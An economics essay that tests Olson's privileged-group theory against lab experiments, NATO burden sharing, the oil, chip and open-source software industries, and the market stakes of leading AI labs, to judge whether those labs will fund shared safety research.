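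Higher productivity at safety research is also less of an advantage for a lab than it was in Kölle's game, where a kept token was worth the same to every player. A leading lab's best researchers may be just as exceptional at making its models more powerful, in which case the lab would give up more by moving them to safety. It is therefore safer to assume that a leading lab differs from the others in its larger stake in safety, the case in which Kölle's results were less encouraging.

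### Whether others follow a leader who profits from giving

A privileged lab might hope that other labs will follow its example. Yu and Kocher (2020) report in *Leading by example in a public goods experiment with benefit heterogeneity* that followers in a 2011 experiment by Glöckner and co-authors responded more strongly to a leader when contributing was not already the leader's most profitable choice. Contributing is profitable for a privileged lab by definition, so its example may be less persuasive.

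Yu and Kocher ran their own experiment in Munich with groups of four, where two members had a return of 0.8 and two had 0.4. None of these groups was privileged, so leaders gave up some of their own earnings by contributing. Average contributions were 7.2 tokens out of 20 without a leader, 8.2 when a randomly chosen low-return member contributed first, and 9.2 when a high-return member did. The differences were not statistically significant.

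When members could volunteer to go first, groups led by a low-return volunteer gave 11.2 tokens, groups led by a high-return volunteer gave 9.1, and groups in which nobody volunteered gave 4.6. Low-return leaders finished with little more than they had started with, because their followers gave less than the leaders did. Low-return members also volunteered less often as the game went on.

*Leadership and Incentives* (Reme, Tungodden and colleagues, 2015) found that raising the leader's pay beyond a certain point reduced contributions, because it attracted free riders to the role and made others less willing to give. Rivals might also distrust a lab that visibly profits from its safety work, for instance by winning recruits, but they could still use its published results.

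Some of the best evidence that leaders can matter comes from outside the laboratory. Jack and Recalde (2013), in *Local leadership and the voluntary provision of public goods*, studied 52 rural communities in Bolivia whose members pooled money for teaching materials in local schools. Contributions rose when elected local authorities gave first and in public. The authorities gave more in public than in private, and their larger gifts prompted others to give more. AI labs, by contrast, have no elected leader, and the largest lab competes with the rest.

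### When the research is all or nothing

In the games so far, every extra token produced some extra benefit. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) also tested goods that are produced only when contributions reach a target, which is closer to a project with a large fixed cost. More than 1,600 students in Beijing took part, most of them in pairs. The experimenters varied how many tokens each player had and how much each token counted.

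When benefits rose steadily with contributions, pairs gained the most if the richer player was also the more productive one. These pairs gave about 70 percent of their tokens, roughly the same as pairs of equals, but more of those tokens came from the more productive player. If the richer player was the less productive one, pairs gave about 55 percent. No player in these pairs had a return above 1, so the result concerns unequal groups in general rather than privileged ones.

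In the games with a target, each player received 20 tokens if the pair reached it and nothing from the pot otherwise. Pairs with unequal budgets missed the target more often than pairs with equal budgets, whichever player was more productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that some players thought both should give the same amount, while others thought both should give the same fraction of their budget. In the early rounds, many of the unequal pairs gave too much or too little.

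By Olson's break-even test, two of the five kinds of pair in the target game were privileged. In one, both players had 24 tokens, and one player's tokens counted triple. That player could reach the target of 48 alone by spending 16 tokens to receive 20. These pairs succeeded about as often as pairs of equals. In the other, a player with 12 tokens that counted triple had a partner with 36 ordinary tokens. The poorer player could reach the target of 36 alone by spending all 12 tokens to receive 20, yet these pairs had one of the lower success rates.

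So the good was not guaranteed even though the poorer player would have profited from paying for it alone. Doing so would have left that player with 20 tokens and the richer partner with 56, and the poorer player may well have held out for a contribution. Similarly, a small lab with unusual expertise could profit from completing a project alone but be unwilling to do so while a richer rival pays nothing.

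The students in Beijing could not talk to each other, which probably made it harder to agree on shares. But they knew the exact target, because Wang and colleagues deliberately left out uncertainty about what contributions would achieve. AI labs have no comparable figure for how much research would prevent a catastrophe.

### From students to companies

The players in Amsterdam earned about €14 each for an hour's work. A lab's decision involves far larger sums, employees and investors to answer to, and a possible loss much worse than a smaller payout, so the experiments can't indicate how much a lab will spend. They are more useful for testing the assumption that only a member's own costs and benefits matter. Kölle's special players had the same financial incentives in both versions, as did the other players, yet the groups behaved very differently.

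Companies may care less about fairness than students do. If everyone in Reuben and Riedl's groups had cared only about their own earnings, the ordinary groups would have contributed nothing and the privileged groups 20 tokens each. Privileged groups might therefore have a more secure advantage among companies than among students, because ordinary groups rely on goodwill that companies may lack.

On the other hand, a lab may dislike a rival's gain for purely commercial reasons. If safety research helps the leader keep customers whom a smaller lab hopes to win, the smaller lab has a reason not to contribute, even if it doesn't care about fairness. Players in the public goods game don't compete for customers, so they may be less reluctant to contribute than a rival company would be.

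The results with punishment are also harder to apply to AI labs. A lab can criticise a free rider or refuse to work with it, but it has no simple way to make the free rider lose three times what the punishment costs the lab. The results without punishment are probably the better guide for labs.

The game with constant returns also can't test Olson's claim that the paying member stops contributing too soon. If a highly motivated player profits from giving the first token, they also profit from giving the twentieth, however much the others give.

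## Evidence from alliances and other industries

Governments and companies have more at stake than students in a laboratory experiment, and they can talk to each other, sign contracts and keep paying for decades. Olson and Zeckhauser almost immediately applied the theory to NATO, in which one very rich country and many smaller ones all wanted protection from the Soviet Union.

### Who paid for NATO

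Olson and Zeckhauser treated NATO's defence as a collective good because a force that deters an attack on one ally also deters attacks on the others at little extra cost. Their theory predicts that larger economies will spend a larger percentage of their income on defence. That goes further than predicting that rich countries will spend more money on it than poor ones, which would follow from any theory.

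In "An Economic Theory of Alliances" (1966), Olson and Zeckhauser ranked 14 NATO members by gross national product in 1964 and again by the share of it that each spent on defence. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated. The correlation was 0.49 for 1964 and 0.64 for 1960, so members with larger economies tended to spend a larger share on defence. Both correlations are statistically significant, and differences in income per head do not explain them.

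In Olson and Zeckhauser's table, the United States had 60 percent of NATO members' combined income and accounted for 71 percent of their defence spending. The burden was lopsided, but much less so than in the hypothetical case of Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, where the larger country pays for everything.

Two countries have a large effect on the 1964 correlation. Portugal ranked thirteenth by income but second by the share it spent on defence, because it was fighting wars in its African colonies. Without Portugal, the correlation rises to 0.73. Without the United States, it falls to 0.36, which could easily be chance among 13 countries. The data are therefore fairly good evidence that the United States carried more than its share, but weak evidence that burdens rose steadily with size among the other countries.

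NATO's common depots and pipelines provided a second test. Members negotiated what percentage of the costs each would pay, and the same percentages applied to every addition. The theory predicts that such a rule will remove the tendency for large members to overpay. The tendency reversed: countries with higher national incomes tended to spend a smaller share of their income on these facilities (a correlation of −0.54). Olson and Zeckhauser explain this partly by the individual benefits to smaller members, since the facilities were in continental Europe, brought in foreign currency and eventually became the property of the host country.

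They also explain why allies bargain less fiercely than companies do. A company gains when a competitor goes bankrupt, but a country is worse off when an ally falls, because the enemy becomes stronger. AI labs are in both positions, since they compete for customers but share the risk of a catastrophe.

Countries in extreme danger may also keep up their own defence efforts when their allies do more. Olson and Zeckhauser observe that Britain did not reduce its war effort between 1941 and 1944, although American mobilisation was giving it more protection. In their terms, defence had become a "superior good", on which a country spends the whole of any increase in income. By analogy, a lab that thought a catastrophe was close might keep funding safety research even as its rivals began to pay for it.

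### When defence also served the country that bought it

The pattern in NATO did not last. Sandler and Shimizu's *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010* reviews five earlier studies of whether richer allies spent larger shares of their income on defence. The studies found a correlation between income and defence share in the 1950s and most of the 1960s, but almost no sign of one between 1968 and 1999.

Their explanation is that NATO's new strategy changed what its members were buying. In the alliance's early years, it threatened to answer a Soviet attack with an all-out nuclear strike, so American missiles protected every member. In 1967 it adopted "flexible response", which also required conventional forces and smaller nuclear weapons. Troops stationed on a country's own border protect that country more than they protect a distant ally, and they can also help with disasters at home. An ally that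 left the spending to others would go without these benefits.

If this is right, an ally's share of NATO's spending should match its share of the benefits. Researchers approximated the benefits by averaging each ally's share of NATO's total income, population and exposed borders. Of the years they tested between 1965 and 1999, spending and benefits failed to match only in 1985, during Ronald Reagan's military build-up. The measure is crude because the weights it gives to income, population and borders aren't based on what governments want. Still, the result fits Olson and Zeckhauser's earlier argument that allies with private quarrels and ambitions may supply more defence than allies who agree about everything.

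Sandler and Shimizu found that the match broke down after 2002, when NATO was fighting in Afghanistan and admitting new members. In 2010, richer allies again bore disproportionately large defence burdens. On a broader measure that includes peacekeeping and foreign aid, this began in 2004. Sandler and Shimizu attribute the change partly to missions far from home, which benefit every ally whether or not it sends troops. But Pedersen, Ohrt and Svendsen (2023) found in *Free riding in NATO after the Rise of Russia* that an ally's GDP did not determine its defence share between 2009 and 2019, and that selective incentives reduced free riding by small allies.

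Even without a correlation, allies might be free riding, because small and large ones might all be spending less in response to what the others spend. A more direct test is to see how a country reacts when its allies spend more. Kuokštytė and Kuokštis did this for 27 allies in *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states’ defense spending*, using data from 1975 to 2021. They found that if all of a country's allies permanently raise their spending by 1 percent, the country cuts its own by about 0.02 percent at first and by 0.21 to 0.31 percent over 15 years. Budgets change slowly, so studies that look only at the immediate response miss most of the effect.

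This is a small amount of free riding. Suppose a country's allies together spend 20 times what it does. If they increase their spending by 1 percent, the increase equals 20 percent of the country's own budget, and the country cuts that budget by at most 0.3 percent. It therefore offsets at most 1.5 cents of each extra dollar its allies spend. In the simplest version of Olson's theory, a country that was still contributing would offset the whole dollar.

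In *A spatial analysis of NATO burden sharing at the operational levels*, George and Sandler (2024) found that between 1991 and 2022 NATO allies free rode most on equipment, less on operations and maintenance, and least on personnel. Governments may be less willing to rely on allies for personnel because soldiers' wages are spent largely at home. Labs could likewise favour safety work that improves their own products.

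### NATO's burdens in 2026

The ranking had changed a great deal by 2026. The table combines the 1964 figures with those in a Lithuanian news report, Lrytas' *NATO skelbia narių išlaidas gynybai pagal BVP* (2026), and an analysis by an Estonian research centre, ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026). Both use NATO's July 2026 estimates.

| Country | Defence spending in 1964, percent of GNP | In 2026, percent of GDP |
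|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.0 | 3.17 |
| Germany | 5.5 | 2.69 |
| United Kingdom | 7.0 | 2.56 |
| France | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| Greece | 4.2 | 3.65 |
| Norway | 3.9 | over 3 |
| Denmark | 3.3 | over 3 |
| Poland | not a member | 4.68 |
| Lithuania | not a member | 5.33 |

Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia and Poland now spend the largest shares of their income on defense. All four border Russia or its ally Belarus, so exposure to the threat predicts a country's effort better than the size of its economy does. Their economies are small, however, so they are not the alliance's main providers. The United States still accounts for 57 percent of total spending, with about 52 percent of the members' combined income. The gap between those two shares is half what it was in 1964.

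Most of that shift is recent. According to ICDS, the European allies and Canada supplied 30.3 percent of NATO's spending in 2021 and will supply 42.7 percent in 2026. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) reports that their core defence spending rose by nearly 20 percent in 2025. That year NATO's members agreed to a target of 5 percent of GDP by 2035, with 3.5 percent for core defence and 1.5 percent for related projects. Spain still opposes the target.

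Olson and Zeckhauser predicted that American appeals for fairer shares would achieve little, because contributing little served the small countries' interests. ICDS attributes the recent increases to the Russian threat and pressure from Washington, which are hard to separate. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 raised the value of defence to every European country, while American criticism of NATO made it riskier to rely on the United States for that defence. Neither reason is an appeal to fairness, and the second resembles Varian's case in which the larger player gets the smaller one to contribute by credibly committing to do less.

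NATO is an encouraging precedent for whether AI labs will supply a collective good at all. The United States had an enormous interest in the alliance's defense and paid most of the bill for three quarters of a century. But it was not competing with allies such as Belgium to build a new kind of weapon first, and its spending on European defense did not help them overtake it. Companies that compete for the same customers are a better comparison in that respect.

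### Four oil companies after Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. Oil escaped from the well for 87 days while engineers designed and built equipment to contain it. On 21 July, six days after the engineers stopped the flow, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell announced that they would spend an initial $1 billion on a system to contain any future deepwater blowout in the Gulf. They created a non-profit, the Marine Well Containment Company, to own and run it. BP joined later and contributed equipment from its response to the spill.

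The four founders had a lot to lose from another spill, whoever caused it. At the end of May, the US government had suspended deepwater drilling, which stopped work on 33 exploratory wells, including some belonging to companies with no connection to the accident. One company's disaster had shut down the others, which illustrates the first premise of the privileged-group argument. The government lifted the suspension in October. In November it told operators that before drilling they would have to show they had access to equipment for containing a blowout.

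The companies were producing two goods. The first, the equipment, is a club good that members can use and other operators can pay to access. The second was the return of permission to drill, and whatever public trust came with it. Nobody could charge for this second good, which benefited every operator in the Gulf, along with the rig owners and coastal towns that depended on them.

The November rule made free riding harder, because it was in effect a selective incentive worth more than any membership fee. Smaller companies responded by making their own arrangement with Helix Energy Solutions, a contractor whose vessels had worked on the BP spill. In February 2011, the government gave Noble Energy, which was relying on Helix, the first permit for the kind of drilling it had suspended.

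ExxonMobil, which led the project, made a profit of about $30 billion in 2010 and could have afforded the system without any partners. The other companies could have afforded it too, but none had built one before the spill. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded in 2011 that the major oil companies had put minimal resources into their own research on spill response. A company willing to pay may have existed all along, but the companies didn't see how much a single blowout could cost all of them until after 2010.

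The oil companies faced an easier decision than AI labs do, because they were not in a comparable race. They compete for drilling leases, but each sells its oil at the world market price, and a containment system does not help a rival find oil faster. Building it did not take scarce geologists away from exploration. The companies also knew what to build, since engineers had just spent three months finding out what worked. The system deals with a spill that has already started, which is useful when the damage takes weeks to accumulate but of little use against a catastrophe that is irreversible from the start.

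### Sematech and rival chip makers

American semiconductor companies raced each other, bringing out new generations of chips every few years and guarding the details of how they made them. By the mid-1980s, they were losing badly to Japanese manufacturers. In 1987, fourteen of them, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, founded Sematech, a consortium for research on manufacturing methods.

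The federal government, through the Defense Department's research agency, paid about half of the annual budget of roughly $200 million. Early in 1987, a Pentagon advisory panel had warned that the armed forces were coming to depend on foreign chips. The companies were worried about their markets and the government about its weapons, and neither was responding to an accident. The research also promised to lower members' costs directly, which shared safety research may not do.

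Sematech's members paid 1 percent of their semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million a year and a maximum of $15 million. A levy on sales resembles the proportional sharing that Olson recommended, but the minimum and maximum made the smallest companies pay a higher percentage than the largest. A company with sales of $50 million paid 2 percent, while one with sales of $3 billion paid half of 1 percent. Olson expected the reverse when members contribute independently. The largest companies did give more in other ways. IBM and AT&T each gave Sematech a manufacturing process to work on, and Intel's co-founder Robert Noyce became its first chief executive.

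Sematech's founders had planned to develop manufacturing processes together. But each member regarded its own processes as a large part of its advantage, and many were reluctant to share them. Sematech increasingly turned to helping the companies that supplied chip makers with equipment. Better equipment was useful to all the members without requiring any of them to reveal much to the others.

Sematech's work on equipment also helped companies that paid nothing. Equipment makers wanted as many customers as possible, so improved machines eventually reached chip makers outside the consortium. LSI Logic, Micron Technology and Harris all left in the early 1990s. One complaint was the new emphasis on equipment, since some members had joined for research on processes. A company that left could still buy the better machines without paying dues. The remaining 11 members carried on, which supports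 Olson's claim that an inclusive good rarely needs everyone to contribute.

A consortium adds less to total research spending than its budget if members cut their own research in response. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996), by the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow, compared research spending relative to sales at Sematech's members and at other American chip makers, before and after the consortium began in 1987. Irwin and Klenow estimated that membership reduced the members' research spending by about 9 percent, or some $300 million a year, which is more than Sematech's annual budget.

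Irwin and Klenow considered two hypotheses. If Sematech committed companies to research they would otherwise have left to each other, their total spending should have risen. If it let them share results and avoid duplication, spending should have fallen. The fall supports the second hypothesis. If that hypothesis is right, the members did not necessarily learn less, because the 14 companies no longer each had to pay for the same experiment. The second hypothesis also weakens the case for the subsidy, since companies that save money by cooperating have a reason to do so without one. The estimate has an obvious weakness, because companies chose whether to join, and those that did may have been about to change their research budgets anyway.

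Sematech's later history is consistent with that reading. In 1994, its board decided to stop taking federal money after 1996, and its members kept paying. At the time of that decision, American companies had already regained much of their market share, and the consortium had seven years of experience. Its history therefore doesn't show whether the companies would have started it on their own.

Of the three industry cases, the chip consortium comes closest to the situation of AI labs, because its members competed over the same technology they had agreed to study. They cooperated, but moved the joint work away from anything that gave one member an edge. Labs under similar pressure might share tests and tools but withhold any safety technique that also made their models more capable. Chip makers had a further reason to cooperate that leading labs may not share to the same degree. Their most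 dangerous competitors were Japanese firms outside the consortium, so one member's gain still helped the group compete with them.

### Heartbleed and the software everyone used

In April 2014, researchers at Google and at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, disclosed a flaw in OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts traffic on much of the internet. The flaw, known as Heartbleed, let an attacker read pieces of a server's memory, including passwords and sometimes encryption keys. It had been in released versions for two years and affected roughly 17 percent of the web's secure servers.

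Some of the richest companies in the world relied on OpenSSL. Steve Marquess, who ran the foundation that supported it, wrote that the foundation typically received about $2,000 a year in donations and that OpenSSL had one full-time developer. The foundation got most of its income from consulting contracts, under which clients paid for features they wanted, and no contract covered checking old code for faults.

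Within three weeks, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports free software, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Thirteen companies, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Intel and IBM, each agreed to give at least $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.9 million in all. The money paid for full-time OpenSSL developers and for work on other neglected programs. Other users of those programs, including banks, governments and the sponsors' competitors, benefited without paying.

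The sums were tiny. Google's minimum contribution was less than a minute's worth of its 2014 revenue of $66 billion. Almost any of the sponsors could have paid for the whole programme and come out ahead if it prevented one more Heartbleed. The sponsors were therefore a privileged group by Olson's break-even test, yet they had supplied almost nothing for years before the programme began.

Deliberate waiting is a poor explanation for this neglect. Suppose that maintaining OpenSSL was worth 100 times its cost to each of the 13 companies. The formula for the volunteer's dilemma then gives less than a 1 percent chance that all of them would hold back. More likely, nobody in charge of a budget knew how little support the program had. Olson's test assumes that members know what the good is worth to them, but in this case they learned this from the flaw.

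Some companies also acted alone. Google was one of the two discoverers of the flaw because its own engineers were looking for faults in OpenSSL. Two months after the disclosure, it published its own version of OpenSSL, called BoringSSL. Others could read and copy the code, but Google designed it for its own needs and advised outsiders not to depend on it.

In 2020, the Linux Foundation merged the initiative into a larger body, the Open Source Security Foundation, whose founders included Google, Microsoft, IBM and the bank JPMorgan Chase. In December 2021, researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a severe flaw in another widely used free program. The White House called technology companies to a meeting the following month. In May 2022, the foundation and its partners presented a plan that would cost about $150 million over two years, and six companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, pledged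 $30 million towards it. Companies pledged more than they had before, but again only after an emergency, and this time the government had also called them in.

The new bodies also failed to find every weak point. In March 2024, a Microsoft engineer investigating a half-second delay found a deliberate backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that had depended largely on one unpaid maintainer. An attacker had spent more than two years gaining that maintainer's trust. Money from large companies does not automatically go to the program that needs it most, particularly when there are thousands of candidates.

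The sponsors compete fiercely in cloud computing and advertising, but none was trying to win customers with a better version of OpenSSL. Each company needed it anyway, just as Oliver and Marwell needed the software they bought for their own work. The developers assigned to repair it were not crucial to any company's competition with the others. Some AI safety research may be similar, such as work on security tools that all labs run. But the researchers who could work out how to control a much more capable model are often the people a lab wants to build it.

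### Before the disaster or after it

The large companies in all three industries set up joint programmes on this scale only after something had gone badly wrong. The oil and software companies acted within weeks or months of an accident, and the chip makers acted after losing much of their market. European defence spending followed the same pattern, rising steeply after 2022.

The emergencies gave companies different reasons to act. Heartbleed mainly revealed a risk that software companies had overlooked and a cheap way to reduce it. Deepwater Horizon also gave oil companies new information, but the drilling suspension and the November rule changed what they stood to lose as well. The heads of leading AI labs already talk in public about the possibility of catastrophe, so they would probably learn less from an accident than the software companies learned from Heartbleed. An accident could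 still change what the labs do by leading the government to intervene.

An accident may achieve very little if it doesn't also disrupt other companies' business. In June 1979, Ixtoc I, a well that the Mexican state oil company was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, blew out and released oil for more than nine months, in one of the largest spills in history. Oil companies did not then create a standing system to contain the next spill, and when BP's own well blew out in 2010, its engineers improvised with some of the same methods. American regulators had not stopped other companies from drilling in 1979, and those companies could regard the accident as Mexico's problem.

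Government pressure is not a complete explanation either. No regulator forced technology companies to fund OpenSSL in 2014. In 1982, five years before Sematech, American chip makers set up the Semiconductor Research Corporation to pay for university research. They were already worried about Japanese competition, but they did not wait for a large federal subsidy. University research was also far enough from any company's products to be easy to share.

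All of this evidence has a selection problem, because people write about consortia that formed. A list of famous examples therefore makes cooperation look more common than it is. Far fewer people remember U.S. Memories, for example, than remember Sematech. Seven companies, including IBM, Intel and Hewlett-Packard, proposed U.S. Memories in 1989 as a joint manufacturer of memory chips. Most of the seven were also members of Sematech. The venture needed other computer makers to invest and to promise to buy its chips, but too few would. Memory prices were falling, so companies could get what they needed from existing suppliers, and the plan collapsed in January 1990. The comparison is imperfect because U.S. Memories would have sold an ordinary product instead of providing a collective good. But it shows that companies that cooperated in Sematech could fail to cooperate on another venture, even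 when facing the same foreign rivals.

Selection can also mislead in the opposite direction. A company that quietly fixes a shared problem may get less attention than a consortium formed after a disaster. If Google's engineers had found Heartbleed before OpenSSL released the faulty version, there would have been no emergency and no initiative to study. The record is therefore probably missing some of the purest examples of Olson's privileged group, and the apparent rule that companies act only after disasters is less certain than these cases suggest. A fairer test would start with industries in which one company's accident could harm all the others, and count how many had paid for shared protection before any accident happened.

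## How much the largest AI labs stand to lose

Before 2014, the companies that relied on OpenSSL seem to have had little idea how much a flaw in it could cost them. Some AI labs can now estimate what they could lose from their market value. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion. If an AI catastrophe would destroy that value, even a small reduction in the risk is worth a great deal to Anthropic's owners.

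Olson's break-even test compares one lab's own gain with the cost of the research, so a company's value is enough for a rough version. Predicting how far the labs' research funding will fall short of the best amount also requires the largest lab's share of the benefit, which is harder to measure.

### How concentrated the industry is

In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, because a model costs a great deal to train and very little to run for one more customer. They warned of high prices and undue influence over regulators. But they thought a concentrated industry might give more weight to safety risks, because its companies would be under less pressure to race.

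OpenAI and Anthropic now earn most of the generative AI industry's revenue, though the lead has changed hands. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) estimate that the two companies together were earning $2.1 billion a year at the start of 2024 and $105 billion a year by August 2026. They cite an estimate of about $175 billion for the industry in June. Every other company that mainly develops models, including the Chinese labs, was earning less than $1 billion a year when last measured.

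The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that OpenAI's share of the business market had fallen from 50 to 34 percent while Anthropic's had doubled to 24 percent (quoted in Willison, 2024). By mid-2025 Menlo put Anthropic ahead with 32 percent, according to heise online's *Changing of the guard*. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) also uses Menlo's data and gives Anthropic 55 percent of what businesses spend on direct access to models. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and other surveys disagree. One by a16z, another venture capital firm, asked customers what they expected in 2026 and gave OpenAI about 56 percent of business spending.

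The labs are closer together in computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, in units equal to one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

| Lab | Computing power, millions of H100s | 90 percent range | Share of the five labs' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% |
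| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% |

OpenAI had only about 0.39 million a year earlier. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five labs together probably still used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 percent. Their share is probably rising. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

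In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models in capability by an average of three months. The average since January 2026 has been four months. The gap in hacking ability is wider. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026, and the UK's AI Security Institute at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

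Many of these models are Chinese. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models, Chinese models' share of usage rose from about 20 percent in June 2025 to 48 percent a year later, according to Bloomberg figures that the asset manager Evli cites. Yet China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

None of these measures is a lab's share of the benefit from safety research. Revenue counts current sales, but a catastrophe would destroy future profits. Accounting also distorts the comparison, because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies, OpenAI counts only its share of such payments, and Google bundles much of its AI with other services.

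OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so if a catastrophe made the chips worthless, much of the loss would fall on the companies that own them. By Epoch AI's count, five large technology companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A lab's computing power may be a better guide to how much danger it creates than to how much it would lose. Usage on OpenRouter reflects the choices of developers who can easily switch to a cheaper model. A company four months behind the leaders in capability could cause a catastrophe while earning almost nothing.

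### What a lab worth $1.75 trillion would gain

A company's market value is what investors think its future profits are worth today, so it roughly measures what the owners would lose if a catastrophe ruined the company. Research that lowers the chance of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth about $1.75 billion to Anthropic's owners, so they gain if it costs less than that.

The table shows the labs' net gain, in billions of dollars, from programmes of different sizes. The $2 billion programme would take 5 percent of what Anthropic now spends on computing each year, the same share that Gan's model assigns to safety.

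| Cost of the programme | Comparable with | Risk falls by 0.01 points | Risk falls by 0.1 points | Risk falls by 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Sematech's annual budget | −0.03 | 1.55 | 17.3 |
| 1 | The oil companies' initial commitment | −0.83 | 0.75 | 16.5 |
| 2 | 5% of Anthropic's annual computing costs | −1.83 | −0.25 | 15.5 |
| 10 | Three months of those costs | −9.83 | −8.25 | 7.5 |
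| 40 | A year of those costs | −39.8 | −38.3 | −22.5 |

Swings in the share price hardly affect the result. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, and *Anthropic is now a public company worth more than $1 trillion* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that it was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on its first day. To break even, a $1 billion programme would have to lower the risk by 0.067 percentage points at the lower value and 0.05 at the higher one. Uncertainty about the research's effect matters much more, because nobody knows whether $1 billion would lower the risk by 0.01 points or by a whole point.

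Anthropic could easily afford all but the largest of these programmes. The company had $131 billion on hand before its share sale, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The sale and a private placement then brought in about $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Anthropic has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, but another $1 billion would add little to that.

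Managers who doubt the risk will see less value in the research. If they put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01 percent, even perfect protection is worth only $175 million to them, less than Sematech's annual budget. If they put it at 10 percent, research that removes a hundredth of that risk is worth $1.75 billion to them. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones. But companies write a prospectus to sell shares and satisfy lawyers, and Amodei has described much graver dangers in his essays.

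The case for publishing research is also weaker than the case for doing it. Suppose a technique would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points if every lab used it, and a third of the reduction would come from making Anthropic's own models safer. Anthropic can get that third, worth about $0.6 billion, without publishing. Publishing is worth the remaining $1.2 billion, about 0.07 percent of the company's value. If publishing helped rivals enough to lower Anthropic's expected profits by more than 0.07 percent, its owners would be better off keeping the technique secret. A high valuation makes the cost of research small relative to what the company stands to lose, but it also increases the loss from falling behind a competitor.

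### Owners, founders and other people's losses

Shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, however much harm the company does. Suppose a risky release has a 90 percent chance of adding $300 billion to Anthropic's value and a 10 percent chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. If the owners had to pay for all the damage, their expected loss of $500 billion would exceed their expected gain of $270 billion. With limited liability, they can lose at most the $1.75 trillion their shares are worth, so their expected loss is $175 billion and the release looks profitable.

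This distortion is worse in companies with less to lose. Pejic reports that OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was 24 times Anthropic's, and that OpenAI had cut its target valuation to $1.25 trillion. At that valuation, OpenAI's owners would still have an enormous amount to lose. A start-up worth $1 billion could do the same $5 trillion of damage, but its owners would lose almost nothing by comparison.

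Some investors own shares in several labs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, reports that Amazon held 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent when trading began. Both sell competing models. Nvidia and Microsoft also bought shares. If an accident merely drove Anthropic's customers to Google, Google would gain more from the new business than an ordinary Anthropic shareholder could, so it has less reason to want such accidents prevented. But a catastrophe that ruined every lab would harm Google too. If research to prevent one saved Anthropic $1.75 billion, Google's share of that would be about $235 million, and the research would also protect Google's own business.

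Investors who own shares across the whole market should want more shared safety research than any single lab does. Pejic notes that Anthropic has joined a large MSCI stock index, so funds that track the index hold its shares alongside those of many other companies. Such a fund gains little when one lab takes customers from another, but a catastrophe would hurt nearly everything it owns.

These investors have little power to get it. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes, and Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through a single special share. The founders' wishes therefore matter more than those of most owners, and the founders could lose their lives as well as their money.

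Suppose a founder owns 1 percent of the company and so bears $10 million of the cost of a $1 billion programme. If the programme lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points, the founder's shares gain $8.75 million in expected value, $1.25 million less than their share of the cost. But if the catastrophe would kill the founder, the programme also raises their chance of survival by 0.05 percentage points. A founder who values that at more than $1.25 million should approve the programme, even if they care about nobody else.

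Anthropic's legal form gives its directors some freedom to act on such motives. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation and must balance shareholders' interests with the responsible development of AI. But fear of a catastrophe does not always favour sharing, because an executive who thinks rivals are careless may conclude that the safest course is to beat them. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in its prospectus that it will not slow down alone, and describes self-improving AI as necessary to keep up with competitors.

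### New developers with less to lose

Olson's theory implies that entry weakens the leader's incentive to fund shared safety research when newcomers take part of its stake. Many newcomers have entered. The venture investor Tunguz lists new or forthcoming models from Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Thinking Machines in July 2026. In the same month, the food-delivery company Meituan claimed to have trained a very large model entirely on Chinese chips, and at one point Chinese companies supplied the five most-used models on OpenRouter, according to Fortune (2026).

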